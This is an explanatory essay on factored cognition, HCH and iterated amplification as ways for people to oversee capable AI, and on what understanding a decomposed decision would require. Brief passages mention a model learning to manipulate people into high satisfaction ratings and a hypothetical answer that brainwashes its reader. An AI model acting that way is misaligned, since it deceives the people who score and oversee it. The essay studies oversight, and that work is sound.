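# Factored Cognition and Understanding the Whole Decision

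## What is factored cognition, and why was it proposed for overseeing AI?

Factored cognition is a way of doing a thinking task by splitting it into small pieces that people, or copies of an AI model, can each do without knowing the rest. Someone then combines the answers to the pieces into an answer to the original question. It became a subject in AI safety around 2018, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI and at Ought, a small non-profit, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A person who could never check a whole plan for a city's power supply might still check one line of it. It is harder to say whether someone who had checked every line would understand the plan or could answer for it, and the researchers who proposed the idea promised little about this.

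The proposal started from a problem in training AI models, which developers do by scoring what a model does. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the right answer when the task is labelling photographs. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do such a task nor understand enough of it to judge how well a machine did it, and the results can take years to appear. Developers therefore tend to score the model on a substitute they can measure, and a model that optimises the substitute hard enough may move away from the real goal. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a model that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate people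 into giving high ratings.

Paul Christiano gave a concrete example of this difficulty in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they do not understand it, but always refusing would give up much of what the AI could do. Factored cognition was meant to give people another way to judge the proposal, by combining judgements small enough for them to make.

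### Small steps and limited context

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought set out the rules in a spring 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each question gets its own workspace, where one person can reply, make notes, or write sub-questions. A different person answers each sub-question in a new workspace under the same rules, which produces a tree of questions. Only questions and their answers pass between workspaces. People spend only a short time in each workspace; Stuhlmüller suggested fifteen minutes.

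This restriction, called limited context, prevents any worker from building up an understanding of the problem that isn't in the record. It also makes each step easier for a machine to imitate, since the record contains all the information the worker had. And it lets people work with material that no one of them could read in full. A worker can pass on a pointer, which is a reference to a large document, without opening the document.

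In a hypothetical case, a city has to decide whether to close an old bridge to lorries. The worker at the top splits the question into three, about load, diverted traffic and repair cost, and gives each part to another worker, who splits it again.

| Worker | Question | What the worker sees besides the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Should the city close the old bridge to lorries? | The answers from Load, Traffic and Cost | Yes, until the city can pay to strengthen it |
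| Load | Can the bridge safely carry the lorries that use it now? | The answers from Load 1, 2 and 3 | No: it should hold 120 tonnes and holds 100 |
| Load 1 | What is the heaviest load that lorries put on the bridge at one time? | One week of readings from sensors in the road | 80 tonnes |
| Load 2 | How much can the beams carry in their present state? | Four pages of the last inspection report | 100 tonnes |
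| Load 3 | What safety margin do the rules require? | One page of the bridge code | Beams must hold 1.5 times the heaviest load |
| Traffic | What happens to the lorries if the bridge closes to them? | The answers from Traffic 1, 2 and 3 | 400 a day drive 6 km further, without serious queues |
| Traffic 1 | How many lorries cross on a working day? | One traffic count | 400 |
| Traffic 2 | What is the shortest other route open to lorries? | A map of lorry routes | The ring road, 6 km longer |
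| Traffic 3 | How many more lorries a day can the ring road take before serious queues form? | Figures for the ring road's junctions | 600 |
| Cost | Can the city afford to strengthen the bridge instead? | The answers from Cost 1, 2 and 3 | Not this year: it costs 3 million euros and 1 million is left |
| Cost 1 | What work would strengthen the worst beams? | An engineer's list of repair options | Steel plates on four beams |
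| Cost 2 | What do steel plates on four beams cost? | Three contractors' prices | 3 million euros |
| Cost 3 | How much is left in this year's bridge budget? | One page of the city's accounts | 1 million euros |

One engineer could do all this in an afternoon. The example is small so that the reader can see all of it. Even so, Load 2 reads four pages about beams without learning that anyone is thinking of closing the bridge. The top worker never learns that the figure of 80 tonnes is based on a single week, because Load 1 passed up only the figure. Some questions also have to wait for earlier answers. Nobody could have written Traffic 3's question before Traffic 2 named the ring road.

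Four of the thirteen workers (Top, Load, Traffic and Cost) join the answers from below into an answer to the question above. Load only has to do arithmetic (1.5 times 80 is 120, which is more than 100). Top has to weigh a shortfall of 20 tonnes against 2,400 extra lorry-kilometres a day and a repair that the city cannot yet pay for, and no page settles how much risk is worth how much driving. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that combining sub-answers to compare two public transit designs "requires making value judgments". They argue that the person's values enter the process only through joining, so they want the model to learn from how people join answers as much as from how they split questions.

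The scheme depends on two assumptions, both stated in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). A person given a piece of a task must be able to name its smaller components, and a person must be able to do the smallest pieces. The announcement's example is defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The bridge tree has no part like the last one, which concerns the relation between the other two.

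Stuhlmüller noted that such a tree can carry out any computation. If it fails on a problem, it will be because people working in short, separate sessions could not find the right way to divide the problem.

### HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a short post first put online in January 2016, takes the tree to its limit. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does. Given the bridge question, Hugh would put three questions to the machine, three imitated Hughs would each put three more, and nine Hughs would look things up.

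Readers of the post asked how this process ever ends, since if Hugh passes every question to the machine, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. One commenter answered that Hugh should reply to whatever he can himself, split only the questions that are too complicated, and send back "I didn't know how to make progress" when stuck. A deeper worry was that several different behaviours might satisfy the definition, including one in which the machine returns a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. Christiano accepted that such a bad solution, if one exists, would take work to rule out.

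Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for a day and may put ten questions to the level below, could do something in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic. Counting the top person as the first level, that tree holds about 1.1 billion people, or some three million years of work, which is one reason why nobody can build HCH. Christiano used HCH as a definition, calling it the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and he wanted trainable systems that approximate it.

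### Amplification and distillation

The 2018 paper gives a recipe for such an approximation. Amplification lets a person answer a question with help from several copies of the current model, which take the sub-questions. Distillation trains the model to give directly the answers that this slower team reaches step by step. Write H for the person and X for the model in training:

1. Take a question Q from a large stock. H writes a sub-question Q₁ that would help, and X returns an answer A₁. They do this k times, where k is a fixed number, and H then gives a final answer A. Store the whole exchange: Q, Q₁, A₁, and so on up to Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
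2. Train a second model, H′, on the stored exchanges, so that it predicts what H does: which sub-question H asks next, and which final answer H gives.
3. Let H′ stand in for H. H′ and X answer many more questions by the same routine, and this time only each question and its final answer go on record.
4. Train X on those pairs, so that it gives A as soon as it gets Q.
5. Keep all four processes running side by side until X stops improving.

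At the start X answers at random, so it gives H no help. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into questions X can answer, and X learns those too. In the bridge example, X might first learn to read off a budget line, then to say whether a bridge can carry its traffic, and finally to answer the closure question in one go. No one ever writes out the full tree, because each round adds one level of splitting to what X has already learned. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

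It does so without the team's structure. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror it. They count this as a strength, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it is a loss for someone who wants to know why the bridge should close, because the trained model returns "yes" without producing thirteen workspaces to inspect.

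A reader of Ought's talk asked why anyone should split a question that one person could answer whole, if the model only ever trains on top-level questions and their answers. The objection seems right for such questions. Splitting is worthwhile only when a question is too hard or too large for one person, and the scheme is meant for those questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the recipe on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a shuffle of 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after the same shuffle has run k times. To find where an item goes after 2k shuffles, one can find where it goes after k, then where it goes from there after k more. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of H, so no person took part. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers did, with about twice the computation per question.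 Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

This work is now mainly of historical interest, and its scope was always narrow. It showed that training can stay stable when a model learns from a team that includes the model itself. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it provides no evidence on whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into smaller parts.

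### Who took it up

Ought took up this work. In its first experiments, which Ought described as exploratory, people worked through reading questions in trees and mathematical programming puzzles in relays. OpenAI announced plans to use real human feedback. Factored cognition also became part of scalable oversight, a wider field that looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The best-known related approach in that field is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. By 2020, surveys of the field routinely included amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version that trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model, and adds intermittent checks on the model by the person and model together.

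Splitting tasks is now ordinary engineering for language models. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, sorts the methods by whether human designers fix the subtasks in advance or a model helps to draw them up. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a framework for running AI agents on long everyday jobs, turns a request into an ordered list of subtasks. Later subtasks receive the accumulated state of the job but not the full record of earlier actions, and a final component combines the results. This resembles the bridge tree, but the reason for splitting is that a long request easily overloads a single run. Ought and OpenAI wanted splitting to help people supervise the outcome, and completing longer jobs does not show that people can supervise them.

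### Three claims that run together

People who praise factored cognition tend to confuse three claims: that the divided process reaches good answers, that it reaches answers the person would endorse, and that the person understands those answers. A tree could do well on any of these and badly on the others. For example, it might produce excellent bridge decisions that the mayor would reject because of different views about risk, or decisions that the mayor would welcome but could not explain.

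The founders argued for the claim about good answers but treated it as unproven. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. In support, they note that human organisations often outperform individuals and that the method needs only some gain, even an inefficient one, but they leave a convincing demonstration to later work. In his HCH post, Christiano wrote that he did not know whether such systems would be as capable as the learning methods underneath them. Stuhlmüller came to define factored cognition as the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces, and added that it is not an approach to AI alignment on its own.

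The aim was endorsement, as the name "enlightened judgment" suggests. Stuhlmüller wanted systems in which any bad outcome would have to come about through steps that people had endorsed. He called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point than the alternatives. His caution is warranted, because endorsing each step is different from endorsing the decision the steps produce. Load 2 can judge that 100 tonnes is the right reading of four pages. This is a local endorsement, a judgement that one step is right given only what that step shows. Twelve of the thirteen workers never see the composed decision, which is the closure that results when all the steps are joined. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano accepted as a fair account of his views, it remained an open question how to make a group of well-behaved agents more capable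 without introducing bad behaviour.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that with a very strong AI, people have to find a way to be happy with what it does "even though, no human understands" what it is doing. By the end of training, he said, the human's role becomes "kind of minimal", with copies of the AI overseeing the AI. Later in the interview, discussing debate, he said he wanted evaluators to reward a decision because they understand why it is good. These remarks are consistent if the evaluator is a team of one person and many AI assistants, which could together understand a decision that no person understands alone. The FAQ supports this reading. The model must learn to answer questions about its reasons in as much detail as anyone asks for, but assistants do most of the inspecting. Getting comprehensible descriptions of a model's thinking is a major open problem in the plan.

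So the founders did not claim that the person at the top would understand the result, at least not alone and not for the hardest questions. In the bridge tree, the reasons for the closure are spread among thirteen people, and the top worker has only three sentences of them. That worker could ask for more, and Christiano's later work on what he called universality concerns how much a person in that position can learn by asking.

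## What would count as understanding the whole decision?

A mayor who signs the order closing the bridge to lorries could have warrant for it, meaning good reason to believe that the closure is correct. She could understand one of the steps behind it. Or she could understand the whole, meaning how the steps together support the closure. Each of these can occur without the others, though people easily infer one from another, as in "we checked everything, so we understand it."

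Suppose the city has used the same procedure on forty bridges, and independent engineers have confirmed every verdict. A mayor who knows this and has read only the word "close" has excellent warrant for the verdict, but she could not say whether the problem is the beams or the traffic. Load 2, who read the inspection report, understands why the beams hold 100 tonnes but has no view on the closure. A councillor has studied how the thirteen answers fit together. She follows the four joining steps, but she cannot follow the nine steps at the bottom because she cannot read an inspection report or a traffic count. A colleague has also told her that the road sensors are broken, so she has no good reason to trust the result, but she can still say exactly how the closure follows from the figures.

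### Grasping what depends on what

A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about the weather, but understanding seems to need connections between facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces how philosophers returned to the topic late in the twentieth century after focusing on knowledge for a long time. One of them, Jonathan Kvanvig, wrote in 2003 that understanding is distinctive in how a person "combines pieces of information into a unified body". He meant understanding a whole subject, such as a period of history.

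A case in Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, adapted from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, helps show what a person grasps in combining the pieces. A family comes home to find its house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes him. Pritchard says the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Grimm thinks the boy could know the cause in two ways. He might simply accept the chief's sentence and repeat it to his friends, or he might grasp that if the wiring had been sound, the house would still be standing, other things being equal. In the second case he understands a little, though much less than the chief.

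Understanding therefore comes in degrees. Grimm knows that chopping onions makes his eyes water. Someone who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict that another vegetable containing them would do the same. Grimm, borrowing a phrase from James Woodward, measures the difference by how many "What if things were different?" questions each person can answer.

Alison Hills reaches a similar conclusion from ethics. In her example, someone accepts on good authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. This person may not know what to say about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions. Hills calls the missing ability cognitive control, which means being able to work with the relation between a reason and its conclusion, for instance by drawing new inferences from it. She treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities,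 which would explain why it is hard to pass on just by telling someone, the way we usually pass on facts.

This matters for factored cognition because only questions and answers pass between workspaces. If Hills is right, a tree can pass knowledge upwards much more easily than understanding. Grimm is less pessimistic. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know what traffic does. Load's answer ("it should hold 120 tonnes and holds 100") works the same way for anyone who knows what a shortfall is, but it doesn't help someone who wonders where the 120 came from.

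Philosophers also disagree about whether the councillor with the broken sensors understands the closure. Kvanvig allows understanding to rest on luck. In his best-known kind of example, a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one and comes to understand the period. Grimm and others treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, so they require a reliable source. Dellsén holds that someone who correctly grasps how an engine works still understands it after being wrongly told that their teacher was unreliable. The councillor is in the same position if the rumour about the sensors is false. Whoever is right about the word "understanding", she and the mayor with forty good verdicts each have something the other lacks.

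### A test in four parts

On all these accounts, understanding shows in what a person can do. That suggests putting four requests to anyone who claims to understand a decision:

1. Explain it, giving the reasons and how they combine.
2. Name the step it most depends on.
3. Predict what would change it.
4. Answer an objection you have not prepared for.

The top worker in the bridge tree can explain the decision well: the bridge is too weak, the detour is bearable, and the city cannot yet pay for repairs. Asked which step matters most, the top worker would say Load but could not explain why. The councillor can, by working out how much each figure would have to change to affect the decision. The bridge would pass if the heaviest load were a sixth lower or the beams were a fifth stronger. Lorry traffic would have to grow by more than half to overwhelm the ring road, and the repair budget would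 have to triple to cover repairs. So the decision is most sensitive to the figures under Load.

If the city wants to recheck one of those figures before it closes the bridge, it should recheck the 100 tonnes that Load 2 took from four pages. The 80 tonnes comes from a single week of readings, which may have missed a heavier load. But if the sensors work, a longer record could only raise that figure, which would strengthen the case for closing. The safety margin is a rule, so it doesn't need rechecking. Neither Load 1 nor Load 2 could have worked out which figure to recheck, because that depends on both figures and on how Load combines them.

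The top worker can predict that the bridge should reopen once the city can pay to strengthen it, but cannot predict what a change in the safety rules would do, because the worker never saw that a rule was involved.

Then, at a public meeting, a haulier asks why lorries can't cross one at a time. Load 1's question was about the heaviest load on the bridge at one moment, so the 80 tonnes may well have been two lorries of 40 tonnes each. One such lorry needs a bridge that holds 60 tonnes, and this bridge holds 100. The councillor can tell whether the haulier has a point, but the top worker, who has only the figure of 120, cannot. Her best answer may be that the city should consider traffic lights before closing anything, and she would still pass the test if she conceded the point this way.

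Someone could memorise an explanation and the name of the most important step. Prediction and the objection are harder to fake, as long as the person doesn't know the examiner's questions in advance.

### Descartes and Poincaré on proofs

Mathematical proofs raised the same problem centuries earlier, since a proof is also a decision about what to believe, made in small, checkable steps. René Descartes addressed it in *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*, an unfinished treatise that he probably wrote in the 1620s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method*.

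In Rule VII, Descartes imagines learning how a magnitude A relates to B, then B to C, C to D, and D to E. He does not yet see how A relates to E, and cannot work it out unless he remembers all four relations. His remedy is to run through them repeatedly without a break, until he passes from first to last so quickly that he barely relies on memory and seems to have "a simultaneous intuition of the whole". By intuition he means a grasp so clear that it leaves no room for doubt. Gaukroger, in *Descartes's Conception of Inference*, reads this as an account of deduction modelled on that kind of direct grasp.

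In Rule XI, Descartes adds that the reader gains certainty that weak memory would otherwise undermine, and becomes better able to make further discoveries by reflecting on how the simple propositions depend on one another. His example is a series in which each term is the same multiple of the one before, such as 3, 6, 12, 24. Anyone given the first two terms can find the next. Finding the second term from the first and third is harder, because its relations to both have to be held in mind at once. Someone who knows why the second problem is harder knows something about the series that they couldn't learn from any single multiplication.

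Descartes's reader does all of this alone. Factored cognition rules that out by design, because each worker sees only limited context. The record contains every relation from A to E, but no single worker goes through them all.

In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof consists in examining each of its syllogisms in turn and being convinced that each is correct. He answered that for some people it does, but most also want to know why the syllogisms come in this order rather than another, and feel that they have not understood until they see what the author was aiming at. He described a similar difference among mathematicians in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* (Poincaré, 1907). Some advance step by step, like a military engineer digging trenches towards a fortress, while others make quick and sometimes precarious conquests, like cavalry. Anna Sierpinska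 took up Poincaré's question about proofs in her work on how people understand mathematics.

### The case that nothing is left to understand

Perhaps the majority want something that does not exist. If one person follows all thirteen steps of the bridge tree, including the four joining steps, there seems to be nothing about the closure that she has failed to understand. The joining steps already contain every connection between the figures, and anyone who follows Load's arithmetic can work out what a heaviest load of 60 tonnes would mean. Asking that she also understand the whole would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who has seen all the colleges and then asks where the university is.

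Descartes supports this view. In Rule III he says we can know that the last link of a long chain is connected to the first without taking in all the links at a glance, as long as we have gone through them in order and remember that each joins the next. Recent philosophers have also questioned whether understanding takes any special abilities. Kareem Khalifa calls these abilities "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one hypothesis against another. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that explaining, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same abilities as ordinary knowledge. Even Grimm suspects that nobody can really believe the house burned down because of the wiring without some grasp that sound wiring would have made a difference. If so, a person who truly endorses a joining step already grasps the dependence it describes.

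The feeling of seeing the whole is no evidence against this view. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can leave people with a satisfying sense of having understood. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, participants' confidence stayed flat from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely. They tested and checked the agents' work, but not in ways that would have revealed hidden faults.

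This seems right about the feeling, which the four-part test doesn't count. The claim about steps and joints is only half right, and Grimm recalls in a footnote a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's that shows why. A Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still declines, and they could go on adding premises forever. In the same way, a councillor could accept every sentence in the bridge record, including the joining steps, without putting them together, so following a joint has to mean being able to use it.

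Once it means that, the two sides are close. Someone who can use all the joints together should pass the four-part test, and we don't need to suppose that understanding the whole takes anything more. The difficulty is how many joints one person can use together. Four is easy, but Christiano's imagined tree with ten levels has about 111 million. The argument also concerns a person who has every step in front of her, so it doesn't help with Load 2. In a divided process, each step and each joint may have somebody who understands it, while nobody has them all.

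### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle described the extreme case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing. He uses the book to look up which characters to copy out in reply, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the replies. The man follows every step correctly without knowing what the conversation is about or that he is having one.

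Searle was arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. His story also applies to people in a divided process, but Load 2 knows what a beam is and what 100 tonnes means, whereas Searle's man understands his instructions and none of the symbols. Like him, though, the workers in the tree can do their parts without understanding what those parts add up to. Searle's critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. By the same reasoning, a tree could understand something that none of its workers does.

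The room also shows a limit of the four-part test. If the examiner passes in the requests in Chinese, on slips of paper, excellent answers will come back, including predictions and replies to objections, but the man inside will fail all four parts if he is asked in English and can't use the book. The result depends on whom the examiner is testing. If the mayor has to understand the closure, she has to answer herself, because reading out an eloquent reply from the system doesn't show that she understands it.

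### Approving and understanding

Most rules for human oversight do not require even that much of her. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper about handing work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) separates oversight that requires a person to approve or reject a result from oversight that requires the person to understand it. Someone can fulfill a duty to approve without understanding anything. Lumbroso does not object to approval itself, since a one-word "yes" can follow real deliberation by someone who has read the reasons. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content.

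Lumbroso's example is a risk score that Virginia's courts use in sentencing nonviolent offenders. Judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison. The state tracked how often judges complied with its guidelines, but following and ignoring the recommendation both counted as compliance, so judges did not have to give a reason for either. The record doesn't show why a judge chose a particular sentence. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2024 that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave White defendants. Lumbroso notes that the study cannot show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. He contrasts Virginia with New Jersey, where a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts found and the legal conclusions. New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed one judgment because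 the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded.

Lumbroso proposes that AI agents record, with every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that someone else can test. This adds the prediction part of the four-part test to the record. The top worker's answer, "Yes, until the city can pay to strengthen it", already contains one such condition. A better record would add "or until an inspection finds that the beams hold 120 tonnes". People easily write the consequence of a mistake instead, as in "If we are wrong, lorries drive 2,400 extra kilometres a day for nothing", without saying what would reveal the mistake. When Lumbroso audited ten such clauses from his own working records, all ten had this fault.

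Lumbroso also proposes a test of these conditions. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and predicts whether the choice would survive a given change. The same AI model then does the task again from scratch, both with and without the change, and an examiner compares the outcome with the prediction. Lumbroso has not yet run this test. A good score would show that a careful reader can understand the choice from its record, but the mayor would still have to read it.

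## Can hard problems be solved by workers who each see only a piece?

Ought began to test this in autumn 2018 with a relay game. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that are solved by finding the right idea and writing a program. The first player received a puzzle and a shared notes document and code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and code, and so on until somebody found the answer, which the website could confirm. Players could read the whole puzzle and all the earlier notes, but reading used up their ten minutes. Anyone who couldn't take it all in had to work on a smaller job that an earlier player had set up.

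The game drew 103 programmers, who started 40 puzzles. On 25 of these the chain grew longer than five people. After 48 hours of combined work they had solved four. (Ought's first count, in December 2018, was slightly lower, at 98 users and 47 hours, with the same four solved.)

One of these players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle alone, so 48 hours of solo work might have solved thirty or more. The organisers warned against this kind of comparison because they had not rigorously tested relays against solo work, and they concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on such puzzles. The relays also averaged only about seven turns per puzzle (281 turns in Ought's count), or 70 minutes, and one person might have needed that long or longer. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

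### The bug that outlasted 41 players

The longest chain had 41 players. Their puzzle, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers below a very large limit that contain all ten digits and in which each digit differs by one from the next, as in 45656. The players' program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit as used. The error was still there when the last player finished, because the program had become too large for anyone to understand it and find the fault in ten minutes.

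A small test would probably have exposed the bug. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that never records the 9 should miss it. But a player had to know what the record of digits was for to think of that test, and then needed time to write it. The strategies that Ought thought had helped included checking sub-problems and spending part of a turn tidying the notes for the next person.

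One player later recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step. One puzzle about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone who knew nothing else about the puzzle could write that test in ten minutes, so the person who put it in the notes had found a good place to divide the problem.

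Ought's other experiments in those months followed the rules of the tree more closely. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with practice and more time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that time was the wrong thing to limit, because 90 seconds made people frantic. Capping the number of characters that pass in and out of a workspace would limit context without rushing people.

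### Crowds that write

Researchers in human-computer interaction had already spent years dividing work among strangers, usually people hired online for a few cents a task. In *CrowdForge*, Kittur, Smus and colleagues (2011) had such workers write encyclopedia articles. One worker wrote an outline, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the results about as highly as a Simple English Wikipedia article on the same subject, and higher than articles written by single workers. The outline set the plan for the whole article, and its author fixed it before anyone had collected facts. If the facts called for a different outline, the workers who discovered this could not change it.

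In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) had workers rate how important each scene is to a film, a task that seems to require knowing the whole film. A worker who sees only one scene can't tell whether a letter in it will matter later. Workers therefore built a tree by summarising neighbouring scenes, then summarising the summaries, until they had a single summary of the film. They then went back down the tree, rating each part in light of the summary above it. On a script of about 4,000 lines, their ratings were nearly as accurate as those of people who had watched the film, and much better than ratings of isolated segments. OpenAI later used a similar tree to summarise whole books. In the bridge tree, unlike in *Context Trees*, answers only travel up.

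In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Hahn, Chang and colleagues tried to produce articles without anyone holding the overall view. Some workers gathered web passages on everyday questions, and others grouped, wrote up and edited them. The system showed workers some of what others had done before they added their own work. On the whole, raters preferred the finished articles to leading web pages on the same questions. The articles show that people can produce a coherent text without any one of them writing or planning all of it, at least for questions like how to unclog a drain, where the parts do not depend much on each other.

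Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) doubted that such methods extend to complex work. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, they followed 22 workers in six teams that each built a web application from a fixed plan of tasks. The plans helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing course when they learned something new. They argued that complex work always needs such changes, so a fixed plan may never be enough for it.

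Ought's rules answer part of this objection, because workers write their sub-questions as they go and can react to the answers. Changing a question they were given is harder. Load 1 might notice the pair of lorries behind the haulier's objection, but was asked only for the heaviest load and doesn't know that the number of lorries matters.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) divided a task much more finely than any of these experiments had. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Single language models usually succeed with five or six disks but almost never with many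 more, because one wrong move in a long series spoils the solution.

The system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh copy of a model. The copy receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg along if the previous move was of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

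Even a good model gets perhaps one such move in a thousand wrong, which would make a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. So the system asks the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and its errors are independent and all fall on a single wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p at 0.999 this gives:

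| Lead required (k) | Chance that the vote picks a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. The researchers used a lead of three votes and a small, cheap model, and the run finished without an error. But the method requires small pieces. When each copy has to make many moves, two copies seldom produce exactly the same series, and the number of votes needed to reach a lead rises exponentially with the number of moves.

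It also requires different copies to make different mistakes, which did not happen automatically. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong about one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled. Meyerson and colleagues threw away overlong or badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

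The result shows that small errors need not pile up until a very large divided process fails. It gives little evidence about whether anyone can find a good way to divide a problem, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the definition of a step in advance. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and they call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question.

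The task also has nothing like the joining steps of the bridge tree, where someone has to weigh a shortfall against a detour. Each copy just passes on the position of the disks. The two-part strategy was understood before the task was divided, and every copy had it. A person who knows that strategy and why it works understands the whole solution without looking at any of the million moves.

### Shared mistakes and plans that fail

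*LEAD* (2026) made the limits of voting clearer. It applied one-step division with 32 votes per step to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters must change places. The model failed mainly at carrying out moves it had already chosen, which voting on the choice could not fix. *LEAD* calls this the "atomic competence barrier". A divided process needs workers who can do the smallest pieces, as OpenAI's announcement assumed in 2018, but a model can be unreliable at a piece that looks trivial to a person.

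*EvoMAS* (2026) describes a case where voting did harm. Six copies of a model evaluated a long logical expression, and five gave the same wrong answer because they all misplaced the brackets in the same way when translating it into code. If a model is right only one time in six, requiring a three-vote lead makes the vote right less than one time in a hundred.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), by other researchers, tries to fit the million-step result into a general theory, treating it as a large-scale example of checks between agents keeping errors from accumulating. It notes that the resemblance is only structural, since the theory assumes sound checks and a vote only repeats the same attempt. The paper leaves out debate between models, where messages can be persuasive but "confidently wrong".

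*QED* (2026), a system for proving open mathematical problems, has a model decide how to divide each problem. One agent writes a plan of intermediate claims and marks which depend on which. A second agent writes the proof, and others check both the proof and whether it follows the plan. If the checks fail, a further agent decides whether the fault is in the proof, the plan or the whole approach. If the approach is at fault, the planner starts over. The system can therefore change its plan as it works, a freedom that Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine found missing from fixed plans. But a single agent writes the complete proof with the complete plan in front of it, so *QED* is evidence for planning in pieces but not much evidence about working with limited context.

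### Wentworth's case against division

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people generally cannot divide problems well. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were kinder, but he later defended its main points at length.

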